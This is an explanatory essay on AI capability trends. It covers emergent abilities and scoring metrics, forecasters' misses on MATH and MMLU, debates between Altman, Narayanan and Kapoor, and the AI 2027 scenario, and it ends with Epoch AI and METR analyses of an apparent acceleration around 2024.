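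To check this, Schaeffer and colleagues had four models of the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact-match scores showed the familiar jump. When they instead counted the edits needed to correct each answer, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. The researchers also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One was exact match. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gave full marks if the model assigned the correct option the highest probability, and none otherwise. The jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared under a score based on the probabilities themselves.

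This is a strong argument that the models' underlying ability was improving before their scores rose, but a weaker one that the jumps did not matter. An accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so exact match is the right measure for that purpose, and usefulness does arrive late and suddenly. The argument is useful for forecasting, because someone who tracks p can see the rise coming.

Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this. On six of their tasks, the loss improved in small models while the scores stayed flat. But they doubted that the lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps, because jumps also appeared in classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

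Some later results support that doubt. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese benchmark, during training. Performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain point, whether measured by accuracy, the probability of the correct choice or the squared error of the probabilities. If that is right, an ability can appear at a definite point as loss falls smoothly, but researchers learn where that point is only after a model has crossed it.

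Experiments on small models support the same conclusion. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on models trained to add numbers that differed only in their random seed, which sets things like a model's starting parameters. The results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around an average, even under a continuous measure of error. An average over many such runs could rise smoothly even though each run either learned the ability or did not. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

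*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews the field and concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not others. Researchers do not yet know which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal workings. Much of this evidence concerns changes within a single training run, which may last days or weeks, so it cannot show whether the best available models jumped from one year to the next.

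### The forecasters' surprise

Forecasters did not do well in these years. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks a year later. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the record stood at 6.9%. As Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
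| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |

Both results were in the far tails of what the forecasters had considered possible. Steinhardt had thought their MATH predictions were too optimistic. The 2022 MATH result was already at about the 75th percentile of the range that Samotsvety, another team with a good record, had forecast for 2026. Progress was slower than the forecasters expected on a third benchmark, which tests image classifiers with pictures altered to fool them.

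A larger tournament followed between June and October 2022, with 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Karger and colleagues published its first results in 2023. Some participants were specialists and others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events of all kinds. The two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which covered subjects from pandemics to climate, but both underestimated AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models did much better than expected on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, and the superforecasters were the furthest off. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that in the opening round they gave MATH scores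 above 55% in 2024 only about a one in twenty chance. The best score had reached 69.6% by June 2023.

Such errors show a break with expectations, which need not be a break with the trend. A benchmark score typically follows an S-curve as models improve, so the same gain in ability adds few points near the bottom and many in the middle. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write this as

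score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), with x = α(C − D)

Here C is the model's ability, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α a constant that sets how steep the curve is. By this formula, the 6.9% on MATH corresponds to x = −2.60, the forecast of 12.7% to −1.93 and the result of 50.3% to 0.01. The forecasters expected x to rise by 0.67, but it rose by 2.61, almost four times as much. The gain in raw percentage points was more than seven times what they expected. The S-curve therefore accounts for part of the surprise, but much of it remains.

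That remainder is hard to call a jump in AI generally. MATH was new in 2021, so there was almost no earlier trend to compare with, and the record came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text. Google happened to publish the result on the date the forecasts were for. If they had been for a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

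Progress can also speed up without surprising forecasters much. Epoch AI estimates that the best models began improving almost twice as fast in April 2024, but forecasters mostly kept up. Its *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, against a result of 40.7%. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. But in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster admits that by early March, their January prediction of the METR time horizon for the whole of 2026 already looked clearly too conservative.

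### GPT-4 and the "sparks" of general intelligence

The strongest case at the time for a turning point concerned GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. According to OpenAI's technical report, it passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-3.5, its predecessor, had scored around the bottom 10%. That month, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had tested an early version of GPT-4 on new problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology, and had asked it to draw a unicorn by writing code. They argued that its breadth made it reasonable to regard GPT-4 as an early and still incomplete form of AGI.

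Critics objected that outsiders could not check the Microsoft team's findings. The public did not have the version of GPT-4 that the team had tested, and OpenAI did not disclose the training data, so outsiders could not rule out that the model had seen similar problems before. Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI. The researchers described their own method as somewhat subjective and informal, and reported that the model did badly on tasks that required planning ahead. Their evidence was better for showing that GPT-4 had broad abilities than for showing that those abilities had arrived suddenly, because they had no series of earlier models to compare it with.

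OpenAI's report contains evidence for continuity on that second question. The company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of Ho and colleagues to combine many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI puts GPT-3.5 at 118.6 in March 2022 and GPT-4 at 125.8 a year later. The best score then rose by only about a point and a half in the 13 months to April 2024. GPT-4 was three points, or about nine months, ahead of a straight line from GPT-3.5 to that later score. This estimate is very uncertain, since the interval for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7, and an updated version from June 2023 scored four points lower than the original. It also relies on scores from after GPT-4,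 because the record before GPT-3.5 is too short and steep to give a reliable trend. Few people outside the field noticed Chinchilla, although it scored seven points above Gopher on the same index, nearly the same gap as between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The timing of releases probably made GPT-4 seem more sudden than it was. Most people first used GPT-3.5 through ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. GPT-4 followed less than four months later, although Epoch AI dates the two models a year apart.

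GPT-4 also gave an early test of whether one developer could get far ahead of the others, as Yudkowsky's local takeoff requires. On Epoch AI's list, no other company's model scored higher until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, almost a year later. Just over two months after that, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a publicly downloadable model that scored within half a point of GPT-4.

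## 2023 to 2025: the claim that the singularity arrives gently

In June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release, talk of the singularity reached the general press. Streitfeld's New York Times article *Silicon Valley confronts the idea that the singularity is here* (2023) described an industry that had waited decades for a technology to split history into before and after. It left open whether AI was that technology or whether the hype was out of control. A day later, Axios' *The singularity is here, again* defined the singularity as an irreversible shift in which AI becomes self-improving and more powerful than humankind, and rated the threat minimal. Bloomberg's *AI Has Silicon Valley on Another Manic Quest to Change the World* (2023) compared a gathering of 300 entrepreneurs, investors and journalists in San Francisco to a religious revival.

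The people who took the idea seriously were mostly entrepreneurs and other industry figures impressed by the sudden fluency of the new chatbots. Axios objected that experts who could not tell where AI would be in a month could not credibly date a singularity. That is a fair objection to anyone who gives a date, but Vinge had made unpredictability part of the definition, so he would have expected experts to be baffled. Benchmark scores give a better reason for doubt, since the excitement came near the start of the year of slow progress that followed GPT-4.

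The alarm of 2023 did not last. In *We're already living in the post-A.I. future*, Wallace-Wells (2025) recalls a 2023 survey in which a third to a half of top AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something equally bad. By August 2025, he thought AI might change the world but probably wouldn't remake it.

### Altman's event horizon

On 10 June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. He admitted that the takeoff was so far much less weird than it should have been. Robots weren't walking the streets, people still died of disease, and most people did not talk to AI all day.

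He attributed the calm to how quickly people adapt, writing: "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes." In his example, people are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, but soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel.

An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. According to general relativity, someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing unusual when crossing it. Altman's metaphor therefore fits a singularity that nobody notices, but it also makes his claim hard to test, because an ordinary week in 2025 can't count against a crossing that nobody would feel. Altman named no observation that would count against it.

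He also wrote that technological progress is one smooth exponential curve, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Exponentials do look this way from every date, because if something doubles every year, the next year always adds as much as all the years before. The curve's appearance therefore cannot show when a takeoff started, and neither can Kurzweil's "knee". "Takeoff" means more than "the trend continues" only if the curve rises faster than the existing trend, which Altman expected because of self-improvement.

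Altman called the tools of 2025 a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", because researchers could use them to find the insights that would lead to better AI. He distinguished this from an AI that rewrites its own code without help. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, thought new research on AI that modifies its own code supported Altman, though such self-modification goes further than Altman had claimed. The process Altman described is closer to Engelbart's loop, which Yudkowsky had considered too weak for a takeoff. Altman expected two further loops, in which revenue from AI would pay for more data centres and robots would eventually build more robots.

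His only figure for the current strength of any loop was scientists' reports that they were two or three times more productive. Even if they were right, research may not go two or three times faster. If AI triples the speed of half the work in a project, and the other half is waiting for experiments, the project takes two thirds as long, so research goes 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI made the first half instantaneous, research would only go twice as fast.

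### The dated predictions

Altman said that 2025 had already brought agents that do real cognitive work. He was less certain about the next two years, saying that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can work out novel insights and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world.

Sam Altman's claim about 2025 was weaker than one he had made in January, when he wrote that agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce, according to The New Yorker's *Why A.I. Didn't Transform Our Lives in 2025* (2025). OpenAI's chief product officer had promised that ChatGPT would fill in online forms and book restaurants. Two weeks into 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) judged that fully autonomous AIs had not entered the workforce. In *Why Didn't AI "Join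 the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport was unimpressed by a report that agents were "capable" of replacing 80% of a call centre's staff, which is different from having replaced them.

The June version holds up better. The 50-minute tasks within reach of a leading model in early 2025 were real cognitive work, but they did not yet amount to an employee's job. Even in March 2026, OpenAI's agents failed most of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company's researchers gave them.

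The prediction for 2026 came true. AI systems proved famous conjectures that year, and those proofs are novel insights in any ordinary sense. The date predicted for robots has not yet arrived.

Altman's company sells the technology he was forecasting. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* calls him hardly a disinterested observer and reads the essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform. Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have ‘novel insights’ next year*, noted that he played up the promise of AGI while playing down its arrival. Both messages are useful to OpenAI, since investors like to hear that superintelligence is close and the public likes to hear that it will be manageable. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) was harsher, comparing many of his statements to sales pitches.

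Altman's vested interest is a good reason to discount the unsourced productivity figure, but it doesn't justify dismissing predictions that anyone can check. The essay's weakest claim is that the change will be gentle. Altman supported it mainly by observing that people adapted to earlier changes, such as the industrial revolution. Zvi objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when the default outcome was clearly not fine.

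### AI as normal technology

Two months before Altman's essay, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor published an opposing account, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that AI would transform the economy over decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the label does not mean that the effects will be small.

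They divided the path from the laboratory to society into four stages:

- invention, meaning new methods such as language models
- innovation, meaning products built with those methods
- adoption, meaning the decision of a person or firm to use a product
- diffusion, meaning its spread through society, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work

Each stage can move only so fast, and people and institutions change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that sudden improvements in methods were certainly possible but would not translate directly into economic effects. A jump in ability would therefore not refute their view, nor does a disappointing model confirm it. They made this point in 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed people and interest in their essay surged.

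Their main historical case is electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from the new motors until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the sepsis.

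How fast a system learns also depends on where it learns. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data and that data improved the cars. This took them over two decades because each round required driving real vehicles on real roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought benchmarks obscured how well AI can do real work. GPT-4's bar exam result reveals little about its ability to practise law, because the exam rewards recall. Automating work such as preparing legal filings would change the profession most, but that work is hard to score because it has no single correct answer.

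### Replies and rejoinders

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor were watching the most cautious users, when the boldest would set the pace of adoption. Hospitals take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for institutional approval.

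Narayanan and Kapoor responded to this kind of figure in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. An American Medical Association survey had also found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as AI use. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. This narrower count is more relevant to whether medicine has changed, but it is older than the models that either side was arguing about.

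The AI Futures Project pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. The two decades spent on self-driving cars may therefore reflect how much data AI needs to learn, which better methods could reduce, rather than a limit imposed by the world. This argument works well for driving but less well for drug trials, where researchers have to wait to see what happens to the patients, however clever they are.

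The most important reply, from the AI Futures Project, is that rapid change requires only a few AI companies to use their own models for AI research. Those companies face little regulation, know the tools better than anyone and already use them. If this is right, a delay like the forty years it took to redesign factories would matter only after the most powerful systems exist.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered that an AI cannot remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent systems to help even there, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape, but this expectation assumes the abilities in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if anyone achieved recursive self-improvement. They have since looked for it, and *At a glance* lists an August 2026 article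 in which they concluded from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

According to a comment on the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement.

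The newsletter also offers an explanation for why AI feels faster than its effects. In the 1990s, people came to the internet gradually, as computers became cheaper and connections improved. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it, and mostly decide not to. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. On this account, most people's days stay much the same because they rarely use the most remarkable features available to them.

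### The scenario in which the quiet is secrecy

In April 2025, two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of the near future. *AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. In the story's mid-2025, the public meets "stumbling agents" that are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, while specialised agents begin to change programming and research out of public view. This scenario describes 2025 better than Altman's January forecast did.

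By late 2026 in the story, AI has taken some jobs, ten thousand people protest in Washington, and most people think AI is the next big thing, though they differ on how big it will be. In January 2027, OpenBrain stops releasing its best model. Only the team that built it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen officials and some Chinese spies know what it can do.

AI 2027 measures AI's help by how much faster OpenBrain finds better algorithms than it would without AI. The story attributes about half of ordinary progress to algorithms and half to growth in computing power, which AI does not speed up at first. If algorithmic progress is m times as fast, total progress is therefore about (m + 1)/2 times as fast.

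| Date in the story | Speed of algorithmic progress (m) | Speed of total progress | Best model inside OpenBrain | Best OpenBrain model open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 | Agent-1 | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | 3 | 2 | Agent-2 | Agent-1 |
| March 2027 | 4 | 2.5 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5.5 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 |
| September 2027 | 50 | 25.5 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini |

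The public finds out in July 2027, when OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini. Even then, people know that something big is happening but disagree about what it is. By December, the company has an AI much better than the best person at every cognitive task.

Agent-3 is the scenario's turning point, because it outperforms the best human programmers and is cheap enough to run as 200,000 copies. The forecast behind it extended METR's time horizons and assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking. On that path, models could by March 2027 complete software tasks that take a person years, with 80% reliability. The reported horizon in November 2026 was at most 27 hours at 50% reliability, or perhaps five hours at 80% if the ratio METR found in 2025 still holds. Reaching even one working year of 2,000 hours at 80% reliability would then take between eight and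 nine more doublings, or about two and a half years at the current 3.6 months each. The scenario's date can hold only if the trend steepens a great deal more, or if fully automating programming requires a much shorter horizon. The forecast treats the required horizon as very uncertain.

The AI 2027 team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but its three lead forecasters' median dates were 2028, 2031 and 2031. (The most likely year can come before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.) In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland described a trade-off between plausibility and detail, since every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. The group has since moved its dates both earlier and later.

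Kokotajlo's record supports the technical part of the story more than the social part. In 2021 he made predictions for the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor called the technical ones eerily accurate, but he has acknowledged that his predictions about society were mostly wrong. Altman is not the only forecaster with a financial connection to the industry. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists among the project's members a venture capitalist whose firm invested early in Anthropic.

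### What the three accounts dispute

Altman, Narayanan and Kapoor, and the AI Futures Project can each explain why daily life in 2025 looked ordinary. Altman thought people had got used to the wonders. Narayanan and Kapoor thought few people had changed how they worked, and the AI Futures Project thought the important changes were happening inside laboratories. Ordinary daily life in 2025 therefore doesn't favor any one of these explanations over the others.

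The dispute is partly about words. In 2025, AI researchers were using AI tools in their work. Altman called this larval self-improvement, Narayanan and Kapoor called it a gradual increase in automation, and the AI Futures Project would have called it a progress multiplier slightly above one. All three also denied that there would be a discontinuity. The AI Futures Project compared its model's curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but continuous. The model does have no sudden jump, but its algorithmic progress goes from 1.5 to 50 times normal speed in under two years, and a change of slope that large is still a discontinuity.

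The word "normal" causes a similar problem. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Mounk suggested to Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still seems fairly abnormal. Narayanan replied that AI should be taken seriously, and he still expected it to take decades to transform the economy.

The factual disagreement is about what happens once AI can do AI research. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, was a joint statement by Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything that top people do, only faster and cheaper, and that if such systems were in use within a decade, things would not be normal at all. The forecasters thought this more likely than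 not, because automated research would speed itself up. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that developers could not build strong AGI in a laboratory, and that the need for real-world experience would limit the pace. Altman was closer to the forecasters on speed, since he imagined a decade of research in a year or even a month, but he expected people to find it "impressive but manageable".

They also disagreed about how much benchmarks reveal. Both teams expected AI to beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this would show little about whether AI could do the corresponding jobs. The AI Futures Project accepted there was a gap between benchmark results and job performance but thought it was smaller, and treated some benchmarks as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research.

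The joint statement predicted that the world of early 2029 would look basically as it did in 2025, with AI still unable to discover new science independently. This was more cautious than Altman's view, which was closer to the truth. Less than a year after the statement, AI systems were proving famous open conjectures. Mathematics needs no laboratory, patients or roads, so the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply to it least. The statement may still prove right about sciences that depend on experiments.

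## 2024 to 2026: reasoning models and the change in the trend

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by 6.5 points in the 18 months between GPT-4 and that release. Over the next 14 months it rose by almost 19, from 135.2 for o1-preview to 154.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Understanding how the index turns test results into points helps show whether this was a jump, a change of slope or both.

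### One scale for many benchmarks

The index uses the S-curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores. A model's score depends on x = α(C − D), where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's steepness. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Only the scores are known at the start, so the other values have to be estimated from them. The researchers collected 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A program started every ability and difficulty at zero and adjusted them until the formula's predictions were as close as possible to the real scores. The formula doesn't include dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

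Models that took two tests make it possible to compare the difficulty of those tests. Suppose α is 1 for both tests and a model scores 88% on an old test and 12% on a new one. By the formula, its ability is 2 units above the old test's difficulty and 2 units below the new one's, so the new test is 4 units harder. A later model that scores 50% on the new test is therefore 4 units better than an early model that scored 50% on the old test, even though the two models never took the same test.

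The scores determine only differences in ability. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the zero is a matter of choice, and so is the unit. On the published index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. Those models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale of Ho and colleagues, so one unit is about 24 points.

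### From working time to a time horizon

METR's time horizon also uses an S-curve, but human working time takes the place of estimated difficulty. For each model, METR fits the curve that Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), with x = β(ln h − ln t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the value of t at which p is 50%. METR then plots the logarithm of each record horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

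If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as METR found in 2025, β is about 0.86. Each fivefold increase in task length then divides the odds of success by four. For a model with a five-hour horizon, this gives:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 25 hours | 20% |

The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that a model's horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), a relation that accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Both scales have serious critics, and some doubt that either can show a jump.

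### The break in April 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of slope by fitting two connected straight lines to the record scores, using a program to find the date where the lines meet. That date was April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, or 1.95 times as steep. They had decided to count an acceleration as detected only if the slope at least doubled, so the result narrowly missed their threshold.

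The test was also prone to false alarms, which it raised 38% of the time on average when the researchers ran it on simulated data with no acceleration. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on how noisy the data were and how long a period they covered. They recommended using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

Epoch AI made a stronger case with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record. The best-fitting of 5,000 candidate dates for the break was 8 April 2024. The index rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. They favoured the break by factors of 13.5 and 5.7. In 2,000 random resamplings, the broken line scored better about 90% of the time on the first measure and 80% on the second.

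The size of the speed-up is less certain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times. On the central estimate, the new trend line was more than 11 points above the old one by November 2025. That gap equals about 16 months of progress at the old rate, and it was still growing.

Time horizons began growing faster at about the same time. METR had suggested that their doubling time fell from seven months to four in 2024. Converted to time horizons, the index slopes imply very similar doubling times.

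| | Before the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|
| Index, units a year | 0.352 | 0.689 |
| Doubling time implied by the index | 6.4 months | 3.3 months |
| METR's doubling time | 7 months | 4 months |

The two data sets share many models, and the conversion comes from those models, so this is weaker confirmation than it looks. Epoch AI's own analysis of the horizons found a smaller speed-up of 40% and dated it to October 2024.

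The individual records are consistent with the trend changing in the second half of 2024. A version of GPT-4 from November 2023 had a horizon of 8.6 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 18.7 minutes in June 2024, close to what a seven-month doubling time predicts. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes in November 2025, an average of one doubling every 4.3 months from June 2024.

### Eight curves and four measures

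A broken line can fit the data better than a straight line simply because the true path is a smooth upward curve. Epoch AI therefore compared eight candidates in its April 2026 test, listed here from slowest implied growth to fastest.

| Candidate | Formula or rule |
|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models and one for the rest |
| Line with at most one bend | A program decides whether and where it bends |
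| Line with a logarithmic speed-up | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t0 − t) |

The researchers fitted each candidate to four measures. The first two were the Epoch Capabilities Index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. (If the logarithm grows exponentially, the time horizon's doubling time keeps shrinking.) The third was an index of mathematical ability, which they built from answers to individual questions in several competition and research-level tests. The fourth came from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

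They judged the candidate curves by their forecasts. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, they fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured its error on the later scores. They then added the next model, refitted the curve, and repeated this until the data ran out. This form of cross-validation penalises a flexible curve that follows past scores closely but forecasts badly. They had chosen the error over the following six months as their main criterion before running the test. They also repeated the comparison with single observations or blocks of data left out, to see whether the winner depended on a few models.

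The two separate lines did best across the first three measures. By this test, reasoning models started with a one-off jump over the others in 2024 and then improved two to three times as fast. The hyperbola, the only one of the eight curves that reaches infinity at a finite date, did not beat the two lines. But several other upward-bending curves forecast nearly as well on particular measures, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine the growth rate precisely. The two lines also benefited somewhat from hindsight, since the researchers chose to divide the models this way after seeing how reasoning models had performed.

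WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line forecast its scores best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on those conditions. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real break. Still, the three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. They are much stronger evidence of an acceleration in those fields than in work that cannot be checked automatically.

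### A break that comes before its cause

The estimated dates of the change don't quite fit the obvious explanation, which is the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the break in its index runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending more than three weeks before the release of o1-preview.

The method may be part of the answer, because it forced the two lines to meet and so left no room for a jump. Imagine that the index rose by 8.3 points a year until 12 September 2024, jumped by three points that day, and then rose by 15.5 points a year. If the steeper line is extended backwards, the three-point gap shrinks at about 7 points a year, so the lines meet five months earlier, in mid-April 2024. A modest jump in September would therefore look like a change in slope in April. The later test allowed for a jump and found one.

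That can't be the whole explanation, because non-reasoning models were already improving quickly in the spring. GPT-4 Turbo held the record with 127.3 points in early April 2024, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3 in late May. But the interval for Gemini 1.5 Pro runs from 125 to 134, so this rise could be mostly noise. The October date for the break in time horizons fits reasoning models much better.

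### What changed in 2024

More training compute is an unlikely cause. From three families of Meta's Llama models, Ho and colleagues estimated that multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 units of ability. After the break, ability rose by an extra 0.337 units a year. For compute to explain that, its yearly growth factor would have had to be about 7.4 times larger. Compute for ordinary systems grew a little over fourfold a year between 2010 and 2022, so it would have had to grow around thirtyfold a year instead. The required increase varies between the Llama families, but even the lowest figure is fivefold.

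Better prediction of text does not explain the change in the trend either, at least at OpenAI. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* compares the pretraining losses OpenAI published in November 2026 and finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the two models split text into tokens differently. If it is right, almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from what happened after pretraining.

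One change in this period was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes successful approaches more likely. It works best where answers are easy to check, which would explain why progress in mathematics and programming sped up. Through this training, a model can learn to write out long chains of reasoning, try a method, notice an error and start again. Longer reasoning requires more computing for every answer, so developers began to improve performance by spending more each time someone used a model. Epoch AI notes that these changes arrived within the same few months, and its test cannot separate their effects.

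Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, attributes the gains of early 2026 more to tools attached to the models, such as programs that run and verify code, than to larger models. The flat trend on WeirdML, where models have no outside tools, is consistent with his view, but it is equally consistent with Epoch AI's explanation that developers had not trained models for such conditions.

If reinforcement learning was the main cause, part of the acceleration should be temporary. Suppose it uses 1% of a developer's computing power and grows tenfold a year while the total stays the same. After two years it uses all of it, and then can grow only as fast as the total does. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, used this argument to forecast that the growth of time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of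 spending. It estimated the growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

### The case for a plateau

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that METR's data did not show exponential growth. They fitted a single S-curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. They estimated that the curve passed its inflection point, where it is steepest and has reached half its final height, on 6 June 2025, and that growth had been slowing since.

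The S-curve fitted the horizons much more closely than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. It favours the S-curve because they fitted it to the horizons in minutes, while METR fits the logarithms. The record horizons on either side of the inflection point were 91 minutes in April and 110 minutes in July. The curve levels off at about twice its height at the inflection point, so it would have levelled off at roughly three hours to three hours 40 minutes.

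Their preferred model has two parts:

horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without extended reasoning, and "reasoning" is what the new training adds. Each follows its own S-curve, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. The two parts multiply because reasoning greatly improves a strong model but is of little use to a weak one. The estimated inflection point was November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then levelled off.

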